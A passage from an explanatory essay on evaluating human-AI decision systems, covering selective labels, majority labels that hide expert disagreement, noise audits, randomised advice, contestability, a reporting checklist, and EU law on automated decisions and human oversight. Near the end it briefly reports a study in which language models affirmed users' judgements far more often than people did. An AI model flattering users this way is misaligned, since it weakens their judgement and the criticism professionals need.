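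An overall result can also hide harm to one group. In Dane County, the score's unnecessary bail recommendations were especially common for non-white defendants, while for white defendants and women the comparison with the judge was often inconclusive. Selective labels make such checks harder, because the judge may have detained more people from one group, leaving fewer of that group's outcomes to study. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, work out when an evaluator can prove that a better rule exists despite the missing outcomes. In some cases they can construct a rule that, whatever those outcomes would have been, makes fewer mistakes in both groups without widening the difference in how often each group gets the decision. That could matter in American employment law, where an employer may have to drop a selection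 test if an equally useful one does less harm to a protected group. Their paper is a draft, and they haven't yet published an application to real data.

Decision time also matters. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists* describes a randomised trial in which 30 pharmacists checked medications with one of two kinds of AI. Advice from a "black box" AI slowed them down, and they were less accurate when the advice was wrong. The AI that displayed its uncertainty led to faster decisions and protected pharmacists from wrongly approving a medication on bad advice.

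*Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* proposes subtracting such costs from the gain:

net gain = gain over the better party − *λ* × cost

Here *λ* is the smallest improvement that an organisation will accept for each extra unit of resources. Suppose a team makes 20 fewer mistakes per 1,000 scans than the better party alone, but takes 50 extra hours. If the hospital wants at least one mistake prevented for every five extra hours, *λ* is 0.2 and the net gain is 20 − (0.2 × 50) = 10. If it wants one prevented for every two, *λ* is 0.5 and the net gain is 20 − (0.5 × 50) = −5. The hospital has to choose *λ*. Serious mistakes are a reason to set it low, but specialists' time is scarce where mistakes are serious, which is a reason to set it high.

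A good result may also no longer hold after a software update. Suppose the classifier gets 100 of 1,000 scans wrong, and nearly all of those 100 are blurred. The radiologist has learned to check blurred scans and corrects 80 of the mistakes, leaving 20. An update cuts the classifier's mistakes to 70 but spreads them across all kinds of scan, and she now corrects only 15. The team's mistakes have risen from 20 to 55 even though the classifier has improved. A supplier that tested only the classifier would report progress, so a hospital needs to test the radiologist and classifier together again after each important change.

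### From the laboratory to the ward

A laboratory experiment avoids selective labels, because the researchers choose cases whose answers they know. They can also plant errors and see who notices. If they assign people to arrangements at random, the result is good evidence of which arrangement works better for those people and cases.

It is much less certain that it would work as well in a hospital. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that many experiments use simulated AI with a preset accuracy, so its mistakes, unlike a real program's, are unrelated to people's. Many of the tasks also have low stakes and need little expertise, and most studies are too short to show how people learn when to trust a program.

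The mix of cases in a test often differs from the mix in practice too. Suppose a team catches 90% of cancers and clears 90% of healthy patients. In a test where half the scans show cancer, nine in ten callbacks are right. In a screening programme where one scan in a hundred shows cancer, only about one in twelve callbacks is right. The team is 90% accurate in both, but a radiologist who gets eleven false alarms for every cancer the team catches may start to take callbacks less seriously than she did in the test.

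Experiments can also give people better feedback than they would get at work. In Baek and colleagues' game, players learned how many customers had wanted a product even when it sold out. A real shop has records only of what it sold, so a planner who ordered too little may never learn how many more it could have sold.

A workplace trial has the opposite strengths. In Dane County the defendants, the judge and the consequences were real, but many of the outcomes were missing. A hospital can move from one kind of evidence to the other in stages. It can first run the classifier on new scans without showing anyone the results, to measure how often it disagrees with the radiologists on the hospital's own patients. It can then show the figure on a random half of scans and compare the callbacks and cancers found between the two halves. If the classifier helps, the hospital could keep hiding the figure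 on a small share of scans to check whether the benefit lasts. Some patients would then miss a useful warning, and the hospital would have to weigh that harm against what it learns when deciding how many scans to include.

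## Evaluating a hybrid system when there is no agreed right answer

Suppose the radiologist's patient has a small growth that may never harm her. The hospital can operate now or scan her again in six months, and specialists disagree about which is better. How she fares may not settle the disagreement, because if she has the operation and stays well, nobody learns whether she needed it.

Most of the usual measures assume a right answer. Over-reliance means following wrong machine advice, so the term has no clear meaning when either choice is reasonable. Synergy is a difference between scores that nobody can calculate without a right answer. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* points out that even for ordinary predictions, nobody knows at the moment of decision whether the team is achieving synergy, because anyone who had the right answer wouldn't need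 the AI. A hospital can at least look back at earlier predictions it has since checked, but it may have no such record for an ambiguous question.

Ambiguous questions can still have wrong answers. Specialists who disagree about how to treat a patient might all agree that sending the patient home with no follow-up would be a mistake. An evaluator can ask specialists in advance which answers are unacceptable and count how often the hybrid system gives one. This catches gross mistakes, but it can't rank two systems that both give only acceptable answers.

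### Labels that hide disagreement

Researchers often create a right answer by asking several experts and taking the majority view. Suppose ten specialists review 100 growths. For 40, all ten would operate. For the other 60, six would operate and four would wait. The majority label is "operate" for all 100.

Program A gives a 100% probability of "operate" every time. Program B gives 100% for the 40 clear cases and 60% for the disputed ones.

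| Average squared error, measured against | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| The majority label | 0 | 0.096 |
| The answer of a specialist picked at random | 0.24 | 0.144 |

Majority labels make A look perfect, although it is certain about cases that split the specialists. On average a specialist agrees with the majority on 76 of the 100 cases, so A also appears to beat the people whose opinions produced the labels. If a specialist who prefers to wait gives in to A, the evaluator will record this as a corrected mistake.

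The second row of the table gives the programs' scores against the spread of expert answers. These are Brier scores again, but the share of experts who would operate replaces the share of patients who have a disease, so a program does best by reporting how divided the experts are. On a disputed case, A's average penalty is 0.6 × 0² + 0.4 × 1² = 0.40 and B's is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24.

Scoring programs against majority labels can make them look much better than they are. In 2021 Mitchell Gordon and colleagues re-examined the automatic detection of toxic online comments. They used a score that is 1 for a program that always ranks toxic comments above harmless ones and 0.5 for one that guesses. The score fell from 0.95 to 0.73 after they accounted for disagreement among the people who labelled the comments.

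Scoring a system against the spread of expert answers requires many experts. If 60% of all specialists would operate, a panel of ten will usually contain four to eight who would, so the panel gives only a rough target for a single case. The spread also reflects both mistakes and real differences of opinion. An evaluator can partly separate the two by showing the same specialists the same cases a few months later. A specialist who reverses her answer probably had no firm view. If she repeats it, she may be applying a different standard from her colleagues.

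Experts can also share a mistake. For decades most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and acid, until Barry Marshall and Robin Warren showed in the 1980s that a bacterium was often the cause. A program that matched the spread of medical opinion in 1980 would have scored well but misled patients. The choice of panel matters too. Surgeons may be keener to operate than the patients who live with the results, so a panel made up only of surgeons is the wrong choice if the target should include patients' views.

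### Noise audits

In their 2021 book *Noise*, Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein use "noise" for unwanted variation in judgements that ought to be the same. An organisation can measure noise without knowing the right answer by having several people judge the same cases separately and checking how far apart their answers are.

They describe an audit of an insurance company. Its executives wrote realistic cases, and 48 underwriters, who set insurance prices, each gave a premium for some of them. For every pair of underwriters who priced the same case, the researchers divided the difference between the two premiums by their average. The executives had expected differences of about 10%. The median was 55%, which is the gap between premiums of $9,500 and $16,700, so a customer's price depended heavily on which underwriter was available. Among the employees who estimate the cost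 of claims, the median difference was 43%.

To audit a hybrid system, the company could give the same cases to several underwriters who each work with the software. If their quotes are close together, similar customers will get similar prices, which is worth having even if nobody knows the ideal price. But agreement doesn't show that the quotes are any good, because a program that quoted $12,000 for every case would also produce perfect agreement.

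Where a right answer does exist, Kahneman and his co-authors use this equation:

average squared error = bias² + noise²

Bias is the average error, and noise is the standard deviation of the judgements. Suppose the right premium is $12,000 and five underwriters working alone say $8,000, $10,000, $12,000, $14,000 and $16,000. In thousands of dollars, their bias is 0 and their average squared error is 8. The company then buys software that suggests $15,000, and all five accept it. The noise falls to zero, so an audit that measures only noise would show a great improvement, but the average squared error rises to 9.

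A company can look for this by checking whether the answers have moved towards the underwriters' earlier average or the software's suggestion. If they have moved towards the software's suggestion, the audit has mostly measured how many people copied it. Some variation may also be worth keeping. Specialists may give different advice about a growth because they weigh surgery differently, so a patient can benefit from a second opinion. She loses that benefit if every specialist repeats the same program's answer.

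### Randomising the advice

An evaluator can measure copying directly by tossing a coin to decide which of two defensible options the machine recommends, as in the analysts' trial. If 70% of specialists operate when the software recommends surgery and 40% operate when it recommends waiting, the advice has an influence of 30 percentage points, compared with 72 in the analysts' trial.

A low figure shows that the machine isn't settling the question, so the organisation can truthfully call the decisions mostly human. It doesn't show that the decisions are thoughtful, since a specialist who ignores every argument would score zero. A high figure is also ambiguous, because people may have changed their minds after hearing a good argument. The evaluator could test this by varying the quality of the arguments as well as the recommendation. If specialists follow weak arguments as often as strong ones,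 they probably aren't weighing the arguments.

A hospital could use this test on real patients only where it would accept both options and the patients had agreed to take part. Old or invented cases avoid that difficulty, though people may take more care when a patient is waiting.

### Comparing reasons with choices

If a specialist says she decides by the size of a growth and the patient's general health, those reasons should help someone else predict what she will do. An evaluator can give her stated reasons to a colleague, ask the colleague to predict her next 50 decisions, and check whether the colleague predicts them more accurately than someone who hasn't seen the reasons. The evaluator can also change a detail she says doesn't matter. If she says she ignores age, her decisions should on average be the same for files that differ only in whether the patient is 45 or 65.

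If she passes this test, her explanations are useful guides to her behaviour, and a patient can learn from them what would have led to a different decision. They may still not describe how she reached her decisions, since people can work out a rule from their own past choices. Passing also doesn't make her reasons good, because a judge who openly and consistently gives young defendants longer sentences would pass too.

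The machine needs the same test, because it can give faulty reasons for a correct answer. *Predicting without explaining, or when algorithmic opacity muddies the waters* (Barot, 2024), written for the French data protection authority's research lab, describes a study by Jin and others of a model that diagnosed patients from medical images. The model was often right, sometimes more often than physicians, but it had trouble describing the images and so gave faulty reasoning for correct diagnoses. Barot warns that a doctor who notices the faulty reasoning might also reject the correct diagnosis. When there is no right answer to check a conclusion against, people have to judge it mostly by the reasons given, so faulty reasons do more damage.

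### Whether people can contest the result

The person affected by a decision may know something that the specialist and the software both missed, or may object to the standard they applied. She can challenge the decision only if she knows about it, understands the reasons for it, and can reach someone with the time and authority to change it.

Numerical scores are difficult to contest because, as Barot notes, a person would usually have to repeat the inference that produced a number to judge whether it is right and propose another. A patient who is told "we think you are too frail for surgery" can reply that she runs every morning, but if she is only given a score of 0.62, she has little to respond to.

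An evaluator can test the appeal process by submitting files with planted errors and counting how many the reviewers correct. Ordinary appeal figures are harder to interpret because they leave out the people who didn't appeal. Suppose a benefits office refuses 1,000 claims, 20 people appeal and 15 of them win. Saying that 1.5% of the refusals were wrong assumes that the other 980 were all right, while saying 75% assumes that they were wrong as often as the appealed ones. Some of those 980 people may have accepted the decision, and others may never have understood the letter. Reviewing a random sample of their files would give a better estimate.

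A system that passes gives people a real chance to get a bad decision corrected. Its first decisions may still be poor, and the people who are too ill, busy or frightened to complain benefit least.

### A reporting checklist

None of these tests is enough alone, and an outsider can't interpret their results without knowing how the system works. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, who judge human-AI teams by their reliability, propose a minimum that organisations should report. In paraphrase, their checklist has 14 items:

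| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Scope | Which cases the AI is for, and when it should abstain or pass a case on |
| Protocol | How the person uses the AI's output, and what happens when they disagree |
| User competence | Who may use the system, and how the organisation trains and checks them |
| Performance | The errors of the person, the AI and the team |
| Complementarity | Whether there is synergy, how large it is and whether it lasts |
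| Interaction cost | The time and money that the collaboration takes |
| Efficiency | Whether the gain justifies the cost, and how the organisation set that threshold |
| Uncertainty | When doubt triggers human review, and how users learn of it |
| Validity | Why the target, labels and data suit the decision |
| Updates | Versions, and which changes trigger a new evaluation |
| Monitoring | Who tracks results and incidents, and who is responsible |
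| Subgroups | Results for different groups of people |
| Fairness of the target | Which definition of fairness applies, and why |
| Fairness audits | How often someone looks for disparities, and how the organisation corrects them |

Measuring performance, complementarity, efficiency and subgroup results requires right answers, but an organisation can largely complete the other ten items without them. For an ambiguous decision, validity is probably the most useful item, because completing it requires someone to write down what the system is meant to achieve and defend that choice. A hospital that can't do this needs to talk to its patients and specialists before it buys any software.

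Ferrario, Facchini and Durán argue that regulators shouldn't make synergy a legal requirement, because organisations would then focus on a yes-or-no result and neglect everything else on the list. They describe a forensic examiner, Clarice, who uses software to compare voices on recordings. She and the software usually agree, and further checking improves the results only slightly while delaying court cases. Her laboratory can still be highly reliable because it uses the software only in tested conditions and has colleagues review the work.

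A checklist records only what an organisation says it does. A hospital can write that a second specialist reviews every disagreement but have too few staff to arrange it. Someone has to compare the checklist with a sample of real files.

### European law on automated decisions

Courts rarely know what the ideal loan or benefit decision would have been, so they mostly examine how the actual decision was made. In the European Union, the main rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must at least let the person ask for human intervention,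 give their point of view and contest the decision.

The word "solely" matters because a bank might put an employee in front of the program to press "approve" and argue that its decisions are no longer solely automated. To prevent this, official guidance requires meaningful oversight by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A lender had refused a German woman a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency. When she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score, it explained the method in general terms, kept the weights secret and argued that lenders made the decisions. The court reasoned that if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, nobody would have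 to answer for the score, because SCHUFA could say it hadn't decided anything and the lender couldn't explain a calculation it had never seen.

So the score can still fall under Article 22 when there is a human in the loop at the bank. The court looked at how much that person's decision depends on the score, but set no percentage. Randomised advice measures something close to this dependence. In February 2025, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court added that people are entitled to an understandable explanation of how the agency used their data. Giving them a complicated formula isn't enough, but telling them how far different data would have changed the result may be.

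In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of circumstances in which solely automated decisions are allowed. The campaign group EDRi (2026) objected to abandoning a prohibition with limited exceptions. An early draft from the member states' governments appeared to drop the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The governments agreed their position on the wider package on 21 October 2026, and White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that negotiations on the final text come next. The existing article applies until those negotiations produce a new law.

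Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Another article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article sets a minimum share of mistakes that overseers must catch, so a company can provide all these features without knowing whether overseers notice wrong answers.

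Article 14 doesn't apply yet. It was due to take effect for many systems in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it, partly because the technical standards were late. The dates are now:

| Type of high-risk system | Article 14 applies from |
|---|---|
| Systems used in listed areas, such as credit scoring, hiring and courts | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

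The radiologist's classifier would probably fall under the later date. Systems already on the market by then are covered only if their design later changes significantly, though those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private clinic could therefore keep using an old, unchanged classifier without Article 14 applying to it.

### Whether oversight rules can do harm

Rules like these could make matters worse, according to Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. Ben Green surveyed 41 policies from around the world that require some form of human oversight. His argument runs roughly as follows:

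1. Governments accept risky algorithms on the condition that a person oversees them.
2. The evidence suggests that people can't do the overseeing that these policies expect of them.
3. So the condition leaves the algorithm's faults in place while making its use look safe.
4. When something goes wrong, the agency and the supplier can point to the overseer.

In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS risk scores in sentencing, although the defendant, Eric Loomis, couldn't examine how the developer calculated them. The court relied partly on judges' freedom to disagree with the scores, but that freedom gives defendants little protection if judges seldom use it well.

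The second step is questionable. People overlook many machine errors, but how many depends on the task and on how they work with the machine. Even poor oversight can be better than none. Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan used a computer program to accuse tens of thousands of people of unemployment fraud. The state later reviewed the cases and found that about 85% of the accusations made by the program alone were wrong, compared with about 44% of those in which staff had some part. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so staff involvement may not explain the whole gap. If staff did reduce errors, removing them would have hurt thousands of claimants. But an office shouldn't make fraud findings if 44% of them are wrong, and the presence of staff may have made this problem harder to see, as Green fears.

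The rules are worth keeping for other reasons. They give people someone to talk to, which matters when the decision depends on a fact that isn't in the file. They also give courts something to enforce, since the SCHUFA ruling would have been impossible without Article 22.

Green proposes that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all for the decision and show evidence that its planned form of human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. This is compatible with keeping a human in the loop, and it would provide evidence that Article 14 doesn't clearly require. The process would be slow, and the public could still approve a bad system. But if an agency first had to test its overseers on planted errors, it would learn with little effort whether they catch them.

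Banks (2026) argues in *Humans-around-the-loop* that both the law and much of the research focus too narrowly on one person and one machine. In her view, professionals develop their expertise and their ability to oversee an AI system through their dealings with other people, rather than carrying these with them wherever they work. She draws attention to the relationships among the professionals who use the system, between them and its developers, and between them and the people their decisions affect.

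A radiologist who is unsure about a growth might once have asked a colleague, but she may not if the software gives her a confident figure. Banks also cites a study in which leading language models affirmed users' judgements 49% more often than people did, and users preferred the models that agreed with them. Professionals who get used to such agreement may become less willing to hear criticism from one another. Developers need to see how a clinic works, and clinicians can help them choose data and monitor the results. Barot thinks the designer and the organisation using the system should share the blame, because giving the decision-maker more discretion also exposes her to more of the risk.

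Banks's essay proposes a theory without reporting a trial of it, but parts of it could be tested. A hospital could count how often its specialists consult each other before and after it introduces the software, or arrange regular meetings with the developers in some departments and see whether those departments find planted errors sooner. However, colleagues who discuss every case may drift towards the same opinion, and a noise audit would then find agreement that reflects the views of the most persuasive person. The hospital could ask specialists to write down their answers separately before they meet, which would record their disagreements and still let them argue about each case.
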